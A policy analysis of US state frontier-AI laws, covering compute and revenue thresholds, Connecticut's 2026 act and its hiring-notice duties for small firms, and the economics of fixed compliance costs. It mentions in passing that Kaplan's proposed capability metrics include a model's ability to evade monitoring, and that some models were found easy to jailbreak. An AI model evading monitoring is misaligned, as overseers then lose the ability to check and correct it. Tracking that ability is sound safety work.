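In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and Singer and Phillips-Robins expected other major laboratories to cross the line soon. A chart in Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* compares estimates for GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Grok 4 and other models with the legal threshold. Anthropic referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves" in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) and published the framework the law requires. This is better evidence than an outside estimate because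 a company knows its own computing total, although a company that supports a law might comply without being sure that it has to.

The number of covered models will probably grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators who use a fixed threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. This supports Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 warning about fixed computing thresholds. However, fewer companies than models would be covered, because one company may release several models a year. The revenue threshold also stays fixed, so most newly covered companies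 would have only the short list of duties unless they already had high revenue.

### Capable models below the threshold

A fixed threshold can also miss models that legislators meant to cover. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan (2026) was responding to a proposal from OpenAI about how developers could slow down together, but the state statutes use the same figure.

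backslashN reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. The state definition also counts those stages, so the easiest way to reconcile the disclosure with coverage, that the figure left them out, is ruled out. Nesov's guesses about the Claude Opus 4 models show how a leading model could fall below the threshold. He assumes 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in total, for which the formula gives about 7.3 × 10^25 operations. He thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10^26.

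If he is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But some duties apply model by model, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, even if that model outperforms everything its competitors sell. California encourages developers to report safety incidents involving such models but doesn't require it, and New York's law doesn't even encourage it, according to Gluck. A company that never trained a model above 10^26 operations would have no duties, however capable its models became.

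The gap is likely to widen because developers keep getting more from the same computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale to compare models released years apart, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach this year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. With the same chips and prices as before, the cost would fall from $110 million to about $19 million and then about $3 million. The rate is an average and may not hold for every dangerous skill, but even half that rate would put today's frontier capabilities well below the threshold within two years.

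Training compute has also become harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining, the first stage of training, accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on other methods, such as distillation, in which they train a smaller model on a larger one's output. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's ability, but the state definitions don't clearly count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller one's total.

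Computing power does not directly measure danger. DeepSeek's models fell below the computing threshold in 2025, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, saying that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as larger ones. Anthropic's disclosure makes his objection look stronger than it did then, and the objection applies equally to the law he signed a year later.

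### How the test could change

SB 53 partly accounts for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change them by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Even if the first report recommends a new threshold and the Legislature acts the same year, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028. By then, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed for a given capability would have fallen to about a sixth of today's level.

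If California lowered only the computing threshold, to 10^25 operations, the illustrative training run would cost $11 million instead of $110 million, which many venture-backed startups can afford. Startups that trained such models would have to publish the basic report and report incidents, but they would still be exempt from the framework requirement and the fines.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) instead recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet, which the state laws treat as a smaller developer. Because a developer would have to meet both the computing and financial criteria, a startup with a $15 million training run would have no duties.

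The lower threshold has already drawn the objection that it would reach small businesses. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks, who has served as an AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that its threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." If the bill has the same revenue and spending criteria as Anthropic's published framework, his prediction seems much too strong, because many startups may train models with 10^25 operations in a few years, but few will spend $1 billion a year on research.

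The threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would capture a fairly steady number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year through 2028. The rule would do little about efficiency gains, though, since a small model with dangerous abilities would no longer be covered once someone trained a large enough one.

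Other proposals would measure capability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought this was "directionally much better than just compute," because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

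In Kaplan's data, pretraining loss does not fully track capability. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower score, 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning probably explains most of the difference, and a limit on loss alone might push developers to do more of it. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so a state would have to choose a common one before using loss in a law.

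Kaplan would instead combine measures of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and the share of AI development done by AI, with independent evaluators involved. He and Pachocki designed their measures for pacing the largest laboratories, and neither has proposed using them to decide which companies a state law covers. A capability test would be the legal threshold closest to what legislators worry about. Anthropic's framework says that such a test may eventually make sense as the computing needed to train dangerous models falls.

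For small firms, however, a capability test would be more expensive to apply than the current thresholds. A startup can find its revenue in its accounts and estimate its training compute from its cloud bill. Under a capability test with no other condition, it would have to pay for evaluations to learn whether the law applies to it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators keep updating compute thresholds and complement them with other metrics. A state could spare small developers the expense of capability evaluations by keeping a revenue or spending test and requiring evaluations only from companies above that threshold.

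## Connecticut's bill, from broad proposal to 2026 law

Connecticut State Senator James Maroney, a Milford Democrat who co-chairs the legislature's General Law Committee, spent several sessions trying to regulate how businesses use AI to make decisions about people. The act he got passed in 2026 devotes about five of its 74 pages to frontier developers. Much of the rest applies regardless of how much computing power went into training a model, and one part covers any employer in the state that lets software influence whom it hires. A small Connecticut business can therefore have duties under the act even if it trains no models, unlike under the California, New York and Illinois laws.

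### SB 2 and the veto threat

Maroney's earlier bill, SB 2, failed in 2024 and again in 2025. It resembled Colorado's 2024 law and would have regulated "consequential decisions" that companies automate. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), a committee summary of the bill and the testimony on it, lists decisions about employment, education, housing, insurance, legal assistance, government services and health care.

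Companies that built or used such systems would have had to assess how likely each one was to discriminate against people because of race, sex or another protected trait. For a high-risk system, they would have had to publish and update a plan to reduce that risk, along with information about how they had tested the system. A person who lost a job or an apartment because of an automated decision would have received an explanation and a chance to correct wrong data. A company that found a fault and fixed it promptly would have faced no penalty. The attorney general's office would have enforced these requirements and run an education and assistance program to help small businesses comply.

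Governor Ned Lamont's administration supported the half of the bill that funded training and research but not the half that regulated AI. Daniel O'Keefe, the state's economic development commissioner, testified in 2025 that the requirements were complex, that regulating AI early was risky, and that companies might leave Connecticut rather than comply. He thought the state should strengthen existing rules instead of writing new ones, and preferred a regional approach if Congress did nothing. He also said that past attempts to ban technologies had hurt the places that tried them. That comparison is weak because SB 2 did not ban any technology. His point about existing law is better, since Connecticut already prohibited discrimination in hiring, and the attorney general's office confirmed in a February 2026 memo that the state's antidiscrimination laws apply to decisions made with AI. But those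 laws did not require employers to tell applicants that software had scored them.

The 2025 bill passed the Senate in a compromise version but went no further. *SB 5 in Five*, a Future of Privacy Forum guide, attributes the failure to a veto threat from Lamont, who worried that the bill could hamper innovation.

For 2026, Maroney's committee took up separate problems, such as chatbots for children and software that screens job applicants. Maroney told CT Mirror (2026) that he wanted to look at "more the use than the technology." Paul Cicarella, the committee's senior Republican senator, said he was "definitely more supportive" than in earlier years. But Brianna January, formerly of the trade group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "kind of a Frankenstein approach" because it combined so many topics.

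The new bill, SB 5, passed the Senate on April 21, 2026 and the House on May 1, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026) gives the votes as 32 to 4 and 131 to 17. Lamont signed it on May 27 as Public Act 26-15.

The governor had good reasons to sign this bill, because it dropped SB 2's requirement that companies assess and manage the risk of discrimination and added limits on minors' use of social media much like those in a bill he had requested. In the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's announcement, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), he praised the balance between protecting children, treating workers fairly and promoting innovation, and said the state could no longer wait for the federal government.

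### What the act requires

The table covers the AI provisions that matter most to businesses, based on the text of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The last column uses the example of a company with 20 employees that screens job applicants with rented software, has a customer-service chatbot on its website and trains no models.

| Part of the act | Who must do what | From | Who enforces it | Does it bind the 20-person company? |
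|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier whistleblowers (section 2) | Frontier developers may not punish staff for reporting catastrophic risk and must tell them their rights; large ones need an anonymous reporting channel | October 1, 2026; channel by January 1, 2027 | Attorney general; up to $1,000 per violation | No |
| Employment-decision tools (sections 7–12) | Employers notify applicants and staff; developers of the tools give employers the information they need | Tools deployed from October 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Yes |
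| Discrimination claims (sections 13–14) | Employers cannot use an automated tool as a defense | October 1, 2026 | State human rights commission and courts | Yes |
| Companion chatbots (sections 4–6) | Operators respond to signs of suicide risk, disclose that the chatbot is not human and protect minors | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general | No |
| AI subscriptions (section 1) | Sellers disclose key terms to consumers and get written acceptance | October 1, 2026 | Attorney general | Only if it sells one |
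| Synthetic content (section 15) | Providers of image, audio or video generators with over 1 million monthly users embed data about a file's origin | October 1, 2026 | Attorney general | No |
| Layoff notices (section 26) | Employers that file federal layoff notices tell the state whether AI or other new technology is a reason | October 1, 2026 | Labor Department collects the answers; the section sets no penalty | No, because the federal rule starts at 100 employees |
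| Verification pilot (section 33) | Consumer Protection Department approves up to five organizations to check AI models | July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030 | The same department supervises them | No; joining is voluntary |
| Regulatory sandbox (section 3) | Economic development commissioner plans a program for testing products under lighter rules | July 1, 2027; recommendations by January 1, 2028 | Nothing to enforce against companies | No |
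| AI Academy (sections 17 and 20) | Public college system offers courses; secretary of the state tells small businesses about them | By December 31, 2026; publicity from January 1, 2027 | Nothing to enforce against companies | No; it can take the courses |

The act also restricts social media platforms from 2028 and sets rules for the state's own use of AI.

**Frontier developers.** Section 2 uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as the other states' laws, but it covers only whistleblowing. A developer does not have to publish a framework or a transparency report, or tell Connecticut about safety incidents. The whistleblower duties closely follow California's. One difference is that a large developer's anonymous channel must give "reasonable updates" instead of monthly ones, so a channel built for California should need little or no change.

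Connecticut's act is slightly broader than the others in two ways. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it intends to train a model above the threshold. The fine also applies to every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, which the other three states' acts exempt from penalties. The Connecticut AI Alliance, a group of colleges and their partners, had asked legislators to keep university researchers and smaller startups out of the definition. The final text exempts neither, but the maximum fine of $1,000 per violation is small for any developer that can afford the training run. A court order could cost a developer more, because it stays in force during an appeal and the state can recover its legal fees if it wins the case.

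**Companion chatbots.** The act defines an AI companion as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Its operator must have a published protocol for detecting users at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence and referring them to help. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must either keep a notice on the screen saying that it isn't one or repeat the notice every three hours (every hour for minors). The operator must also prevent the chatbot from, among other things, starting a romantic exchange with a child or making a child feel guilty for logging off.

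Readers of the act disagree about whether families can sue. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), the state's main business lobby, believes that minors can, while FPF reads the chatbot sections as leaving enforcement to the attorney general. Section 6, on minors, provides that the attorney general "solely" enforces it, which favors FPF's reading. But section 6 lacks section 5's express ban on private lawsuits, so a lawyer for an injured child could argue that section 6 allows them.

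The subscription rule has received less attention than the chatbot rules, but it could reach more small firms. It covers businesses of any size operating in Connecticut that sell a resident a subscription to a product that "uses or incorporates" AI. A two-person company with a $5-a-month meal-planning app would have to tell customers in writing about any usage limits and whether it can cut features later, and get their written acceptance before charging them. The same applies to renewals if the limits have changed. Most online sellers already show customers a page of terms with a button to accept them, so the extra work is probably modest if a click counts as written acceptance, which the rule leaves unclear.

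**Synthetic content and layoffs.** The labeling rule has a high threshold and exempts sales to other businesses. Providers need only embed the data as far as is commercially and technically reasonable, and they may leave out trade secrets. The layoff rule adds one question to a notice employers already have to file.

In Connecticut's verification pilot, an independent organization would check whether an AI model meets standards for preventing harms such as injury, property damage and loss of privacy. If the model later hurt somebody, the developer could use the passing result as evidence in a private lawsuit, but not against the attorney general or a state agency. Illinois requires annual audits of large frontier developers, while Connecticut is first testing a voluntary market for verification, with an evaluation due by the end of 2028.

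### The company with 20 employees

Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, concluded that the hiring rules are the provisions most likely to affect businesses. Suppose the company advertises four jobs a year and gets 150 applications for each. Its software scores every applicant, and the owner reads the 20 applications with the highest scores.

This software is an "automated employment-related decision technology" under section 7, because it processes personal data and its output is a substantial factor in the decision. A factor is substantial if it "meaningfully alters the outcome." The score meets this test because the owner never sees 130 of the 150 applications for each job. If the owner read all 150 and used the software only to sort them by date, the act would not apply. The act also excludes software for scheduling and productivity monitoring, and ordinary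 spreadsheets and databases that don't influence the decision.

The company has to give each applicant a written notice before it decides. The notice must include:

- the fact that the company uses such a tool, and the tool's trade name
- the tool's purpose and the kind of decision involved
- the categories of personal data the tool analyzes, and how it assesses them
- where the data comes from
- how to contact the company

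If applicants interact with the tool directly, for instance in an automated interview, the company must tell them they are doing so unless that is obvious. The company does not have to test the tool for bias, write a risk assessment or explain a rejection.

Six hundred people a year would receive the notice, but the company can use the same text for all of them until it changes its software. Drafting it might take a day, mostly to get answers about the data. The software's developer must give the company the information it needs, and the two can agree in a contract that the developer will handle the notices. A company of 20 would be wise to ask for such a contract.

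The developer's duty applies only to tools that somebody marketed, configured, sold or licensed for influencing employment decisions, a limit that matters to small firms. If the owner instead takes the cheapest route, pasting résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asking it to rank them, the chatbot could still be a covered tool, but its developer may owe the company no information. The owner would then have to explain in the notice how a large language model assesses a résumé, which is hard to do accurately and could be harder than describing a tool built for hiring.

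The company's deadlines come in stages:

1. From October 1, 2026, it cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to the software. The human rights commission or a court may consider evidence that it tested for bias.
2. From October 1, 2027, the notice rules apply to tools that employers deploy on or after that date.
3. After December 31, 2027, the cure period no longer covers new violations.

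The attorney general may give a company 60 days to correct a violation, but only if the violation happens by the end of 2027. The notice duties start in October 2027, so only notice violations in the last three months of that year can qualify. A company that forgot its notices in November 2027 might get 60 days to fix the problem, but if it forgot them in January 2028, the attorney general could go straight to court. Even for 2027 violations, the attorney general decides whether a violation is curable and whether to offer the company a chance to fix it.

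The act is less clear about a tool the company already has. To "deploy" means to put a tool into use, so software that the company installed in 2025 and never replaced might fall outside the rules. But section 10 refers to deploying a tool to produce output about a particular applicant, which suggests that every new round of hiring counts as deployment. Sending the notice anyway costs less than asking a lawyer which reading is right.

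State guidance has added some confusion about the start date. The Connecticut Attorney General's September 2026 press release, *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), told consumers that they would gain new rights on October 1, 2026. It listed employers' written notices among the new requirements without mentioning the 2027 date. A small employer who read only the press release might have started a year early.

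The company's other AI product, the customer-service chatbot, needs no changes because the definition of a companion excludes a chatbot that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service. The exclusion applies as long as nobody markets the chatbot as a companion.

The act requires this company to write one document and keep it up to date, and makes it clearer that the company is responsible for what its hiring software does. Neither comes from section 2, the frontier section, so repealing that section would not change the company's costs.

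### What businesses opposed and what they won

Employers also focused on the hiring rules. Their testimony, collected in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), concerns a committee draft that required more than the final act. CBIA asked for narrower definitions, more time and exemptions for small businesses. The Connecticut Restaurant and Hospitality Association gave examples of how the rules might affect a small restaurant. LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, warned of new compliance costs for organizations already short of staff and money. The American Staffing Association said its members could neither let applicants opt out of automated screening nor send them notices after a decision.

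Many of these complaints had an effect. The act drops the draft's right to examine and correct third-party data used in an employment decision. It also drops the opt-outs and the notices after the decision. The cable and telecommunications association NECTA complained that the hiring rules had no cure period, and the act provides a short one. The staffing association asked legislators to confirm that a pop-up would satisfy the notice requirement, but the act requires only that the notice be written.

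CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), published a week after the final vote, describes the group's own gains, including clearer definitions of the covered tools, limits on what employers must disclose, protection for trade secrets, and enforcement by the attorney general instead of private lawsuits. The last was a real victory, because unions had pushed hard for private lawsuits. CBIA did not get the small-business exemption, which would have mattered most to a company with 20 employees. The lack of an exemption is the best evidence in Connecticut for the claim that AI laws bind small firms.

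The group still objects that the act penalizes employers, particularly those without large HR teams, for using ordinary software. It singles out the clause that bars automated tools as a defense to discrimination claims, which it says expands liability. This is hard to reconcile with its March testimony that the hiring rules were unnecessary because state law already protected employees. If employers were already liable for discriminating with software, the clause adds little. The notices are a more plausible source of lawsuits, because a rejected applicant who learns that a program scored her has a reason to ask how. A small employer would also find it harder to produce the evidence of bias testing that a court may consider, since it would probably have to get that evidence from the software company.

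The final text explicitly excludes customer-service tools from the chatbot rules, which weakens CBIA's concern that the rules may cover them. The exclusion requires the business to use the chatbot "only" for the listed purposes, so a chatbot that also has other uses could still fall under the rules.

CBIA and the bill's supporters agree about whom the frontier section covers. CBIA calls the section "narrowly targeted at a small subset of advanced AI developers" and says it worked to keep the duties away from businesses that merely use AI. It still objects that Connecticut already had strong whistleblower laws and that special rules for one industry set a precedent. These concerns may be reasonable, but they are not about the cost to small businesses. CBIA is the state's main business lobby and had good reason to look for such a cost, so its description of the covered companies as "primarily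 large, well-capitalized" is strong evidence that the section imposes no direct duty on ordinary small firms.

### Small firms in favor, and the help they get

Some small companies supported the bill. Rock Vitale, whose firm Easie helps businesses in more than 40 industries adopt AI, testified that concentrating on employment decisions was a "smart, focused approach" and that people should know when AI affects their livelihood. He also proposed seven changes. Matthew Wallace, who heads VRSim, a small maker of virtual-reality training systems, called the bill "a strategic investment in Connecticut's future." Another supporter, Ted Yang, asked legislators to keep the requirements manageable for small companies.

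Their support also concerned the committee draft, so it is weaker evidence about the final act than it looks. Vitale liked a provision that made bias testing a defense to discrimination claims, but the act only lets courts consider such testing as evidence. Wallace valued a program that would have let companies test new products under relaxed rules. The act only includes a plan for such a program, with recommendations not due until 2028. Both men also sell technology, so they may be more comfortable with AI rules than a bistro owner.

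The AI Academy is the act's most concrete help for small businesses. By the end of 2026 it must offer courses that prepare them to use AI in marketing and management. From January the secretary of the state must publicize the courses through the office's usual contacts with small firms. By July 2027 a state technology committee must work with colleges and other training providers on programs that teach the use of AI in small-business marketing and operations. CBIA strongly supports this part of the act.

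These courses teach businesses how to use AI, not how to comply with the law. SB 2 would have created a program to help small businesses comply, but the 2026 act has no equivalent, even though its notice rule does not exempt them. A model notice on the attorney general's website would probably save a 20-person company more compliance time than a marketing course. Funding is also a problem, because the secretary of the state has to do the publicity "within available appropriations," and several agencies told the committee that the governor's budget did not cover their new duties under the bill.

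### The 2027 session

The act created a working group to recommend further legislation, with a report due on February 1, 2027. Two of the group's 16 voting seats are for representatives of small businesses. CT-N, the state's public affairs network, lists recordings of the group's meetings on September 14 and November 16, 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group September 14th Meeting*, 2026; *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group November 16th Meeting*, 2026).

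It must recommend ways to help small firms adopt AI, including AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It must also consider who should be liable when an agent makes a mistake while acting for a small business. If a florist's ordering agent buys 5,000 roses instead of 500, for example, someone has to pay for the extra 4,500. A rule that put the loss on the agent's developer would help the florist, though the developer might then charge more for the agent.

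The group must also propose legislation to regulate general-purpose AI models. For this task, the act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality," handles a wide range of tasks competently and can form part of other products. The definition has no computing threshold or revenue test. A bill that used it unchanged could cover a startup that had spent a few hundred thousand dollars training a small model, even though such a startup falls well outside section 2.

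## Why a fixed compliance cost weighs more on a small firm

The first premise of the small-business argument is that obeying a law has a large cost, and that the cost does not shrink with the size of the firm. The second half of that premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose that compliance costs a firm a fixed amount F each year plus a share v of its revenue R. As a share of revenue, the burden is

(F + vR) / R = F/R + v.

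Only the first term depends on the firm's size. If F is $100,000 and v is zero, the burden is 5% of revenue for a firm with $2 million in revenue and 0.02% for a firm with $500 million. With a 10% profit margin, the smaller firm loses half its profit. It can't easily pass the cost on to customers, because a large competitor needs to raise its prices by only 0.02% to recover the same $100,000.

The table shows how the burden changes if part of the cost grows with revenue, or if the law exempts firms with revenue of $500 million or less.

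| Annual revenue | F = $100,000, v = 0 | F = $100,000, v = 1% | F = $100,000, v = 0, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 5% | 6% | 0 |
| $20 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0 |
| $499 million | 0.02% | 1.02% | 0 |
| $501 million | 0.02% | 1.02% | 0.02% |

With no variable cost, the smallest firm's burden is about 250 times the largest firm's. Adding a variable cost of 1% of revenue reduces that ratio to about six. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on how much of the total cost is fixed, not only on whether a law imposes some fixed cost.

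The exemption spares companies below the revenue threshold, but a company that crosses it takes on the full fixed cost at once. In the table, that cost is 0.02% of revenue, which is too little to change anyone's plans, but a larger one might. Suppose F were $5 million and a company kept 10 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit. Growing from $499 million to $501 million would earn it $200,000 but add $5 million in compliance costs. It would do better to stay below the threshold unless it expected to grow by about $50 million or more.

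The formula simplifies a few things that matter for startups. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford if it has raised $3 million and sold almost nothing. A $100,000 cost would take about 3% of that company's funding. One-time costs are also easier to bear than annual ones, at least for a firm that survives long enough to spread them over several years. F also varies between firms, since a small firm may copy a template while a large one pays a team of lawyers to write something new.

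### How the measured burden varies with size

Business groups often cite estimates by the economists Nicole and Mark Crain. The National Association of Manufacturers commissioned the latest edition, Crain and Crain (2023), *The Cost of Federal Regulation to the U.S. Economy*. The association's *The Cost of Regulations* puts the annual cost of federal rules at $50,100 per employee for manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees, compared with $29,100 for the average manufacturer. The largest firms pay $24,800 per employee, according to *Federal Rules and Regs a $3 Trillion Yearly Noose*, a summary by the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, an advocacy group.

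The small manufacturers' burden per employee is therefore about twice the large ones'. That is a real disadvantage, but a purely fixed cost would produce a much bigger one, because a firm with 20 employees would pay 50 times as much per employee as a firm with 1,000. If those two sizes represent the small and the large manufacturer, the Crains' figures imply a fixed cost of about $516,000 a year and a variable cost of about $24,300 per employee. On that rough calculation, half of the small manufacturer's burden is fixed and half would grow with the firm.

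Advocates sometimes make the gap look larger by comparing small manufacturers with firms of every kind. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told a Senate small-business hearing that small manufacturers pay $34,671 per employee, more than three times what the average US company pays. Much of this difference comes from the industry, because manufacturers of all sizes face heavier regulation than businesses such as shops. In the same statement, the Chamber put the cost for businesses with 50 or fewer employees at nearly 20% above the average for all businesses. Fox Business' *Federal regulations cost small manufacturers $50K per employee* gives a newer average of about $12,800 for firms of all sizes and sectors, and comparing that with the figure in its title would repeat the mistake.

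The Crains' totals are also hard to verify. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2014), commenting on an earlier edition, pointed out that regulation's costs to the private sector, unlike government spending, are not recorded in any budget. It considered the study an important contribution but warned that no method of measuring these costs is perfect. The executive summary of the 2023 edition, published by the National Association of Manufacturers (2023), puts the total at $3.079 trillion, or 12% of GDP. It attributes 67% of this to "economic" regulation, which usually means rules about prices, competition and who may enter a market. Tax compliance, probably the closest thing in the study to filing reports under an AI law, accounts for 10%.

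A different method gives much lower cost estimates and a different pattern. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measures what firms pay their own employees to comply with government rules. It uses a federal database of the tasks that workers in each occupation perform, and rates 19,636 tasks by how closely they relate to regulation. These ratings give a rough estimate of how much of each job, such as compliance officer or insurance clerk, consists of following rules. The paper applies those shares to wage data from about 1.2 million US workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

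The measure responds to changes in the law. It rose among credit card issuers after Congress restricted card fees in 2009, and it fell in oil and gas extraction after a 2005 law exempted the industry's facilities from some environmental rules. In both cases, similar industries that the law did not affect showed no comparable change.

Trebbi and colleagues estimate that the average firm spends between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they define it. The Crains' figure is equivalent to 19% of payroll, even though they count only federal rules and Trebbi and colleagues include state and local ones. The Crains' "economic" category probably explains more of the difference than outside lawyers and equipment do. Those can't explain much, because labor made up 68% of manufacturers' compliance costs in a 2014 survey by the manufacturers' association itself.

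The share of the wage bill spent on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees, then falls. In the version later published in *The Review of Financial Studies*, Trebbi and Zhang report that the burden on firms with around 500 employees is 47% greater than on the smallest firms and 18% greater than on the largest. These figures imply that the share is about 25% higher at the largest firms than at the smallest, the opposite of what we would expect from premise 1. For individual workplaces, rather than whole firms, the share peaks at between 309 and 344 employees.

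Exemptions and fixed costs explain most of this shape. Legislators exempt small firms from many rules, so a company takes on new duties as it grows past each threshold. Fixed costs have the opposite effect, because a large company can spread the salaries of compliance specialists over more staff. The researchers also tested whether regulators inspect small firms less, and found no evidence that this mattered. For the smallest firms in these data, exemptions more than offset the burden of fixed costs.

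The measure omits the cost of outside lawyers and accountants and the one-time cost of learning what a new rule requires, both of which a small firm is especially likely to have. A firm with ten employees probably has no compliance officer, so it may pay an accountant for work that a larger firm does in-house. In surveys, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, though the share could be much higher for the smallest firms. The omitted costs would have to raise the smallest firms' measured costs by almost half to close the gap with mid-sized firms, even if mid-sized firms had no omitted costs.

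Trebbi and colleagues also cite a 1995 study by Hopkins that supports the small-business argument for a narrower set of costs, paperwork and tax compliance. These costs took up about twice as large a share of revenue at the smallest firms in his sample as at the largest. Almost every business has to file taxes, so exemptions do less to hide the fixed cost of tax compliance.

The US data therefore reflect the many exemptions that small firms already have. They suggest that the frontier laws' thresholds should work as intended, at least for the direct cost. They are less useful for judging a rule with no exemption, such as Connecticut's requirement for notices to job applicants, where Hopkins's paperwork result is probably the better guide.

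### When an exemption makes sense

Economists call lighter rules for smaller firms regulatory tiering. The standard analysis is *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985). In its model, the government taxes firms for the harm they do to others, and both the firms and the regulator bear costs when the tax is collected. Brock and Evans show that if compliance has economies of scale, replacing a single rule for all firms with tiered rules can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off.

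Suppose a rule costs every firm $100,000 a year and prevents harm worth 1% of the firm's revenue. At a firm with $2 million in revenue, society pays $100,000 to prevent $20,000 of harm. At a firm with $500 million in revenue, the same $100,000 prevents $5 million of harm. The rule breaks even at $10 million in revenue, so the legislature should exempt firms smaller than that. Counting the regulator's costs would raise this threshold.

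This reasoning depends on harm growing with the size of the firm, which is plausible for factory smoke but much less certain for frontier AI, because a developer with little revenue could train a dangerous model. The laws partly address this by using computing power as well as revenue to decide which developers are covered, and by requiring a short report from smaller frontier developers. Still, the revenue threshold does more to limit the burden on small companies than to identify dangerous ones. A legislator who thinks small developers pose a serious risk could accept Brock and Evans's account of compliance costs and still want a lower threshold.

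Another drawback of an exemption is that firms may avoid growing past its size limit. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor laws start to apply at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) explains that a firm of that size must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and report monthly on all its labor contracts. Dismissing ten or more workers at once also becomes more expensive.

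The study used tax records covering about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and focused on manufacturing. Far more manufacturers had 49 employees than 50. Of those with 49, 12% stayed at that number for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 employees and 2% at 52. Firms just below the 50-employee threshold were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some of them would have grown if crossing it had added no legal costs.

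To estimate the cost behind this behavior, the economists modeled each owner as choosing between staying at 49 employees and growing enough to justify the cost of the regulation. A fixed cost and a cost per worker produce different patterns in firm size. A fixed cost makes firms bunch just below the threshold and leaves a gap just above it, but it gives firms well past the threshold no reason to stay smaller. A cost per worker makes every regulated firm hire fewer people, however large it is.

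The French data mainly show the second pattern. The regulations act like a tax of 2.3% on labor, and the estimated fixed part is actually negative, at about minus 94% of one worker's annual wage. Measured in average wages, a firm with n employees pays

0.023n − 0.94.

The cost is about a fifth of one wage at 50 employees and more than ten wages at 500. As a share of payroll, it rises from 0.4% to 2.1%, so the larger firm is worse off. Garicano and colleagues suggest that firms recover some of the cost because the records they must keep also help them manage their staff, so the negative figure needn't mean that any part of the law is free.

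Small firms gained in this model. Large firms hired fewer people, which lowered wages, so firms below the threshold could hire more cheaply without obeying the rules. If wages adjusted freely, small firms' profits rose by about 7%. Workers and large firms lost. The total loss was about 1.3% of GDP with flexible wages, and 3.4% with the more rigid wages that the economists thought realistic for France, mostly because of higher unemployment.

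Little of this applies to a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Thousands of French manufacturers have close to 50 employees, while very few companies train frontier models and have revenue near $500 million. The laws also cover too few employers to lower wages in general, so small businesses probably won't benefit from lower wages as they did in France.

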